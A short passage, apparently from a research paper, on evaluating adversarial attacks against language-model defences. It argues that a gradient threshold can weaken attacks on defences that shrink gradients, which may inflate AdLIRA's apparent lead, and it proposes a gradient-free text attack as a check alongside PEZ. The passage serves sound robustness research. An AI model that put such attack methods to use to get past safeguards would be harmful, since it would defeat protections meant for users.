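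The threshold also makes the scores harder to interpret. If a defence makes gradients smaller, the threshold removes more of them and the attack gets weaker, even if harmful embeddings are still close by. Some of AdLIRA's lead in the embedding test could come from this. PEZ also relies on gradients, so a text attack that doesn't use them would be a better check.
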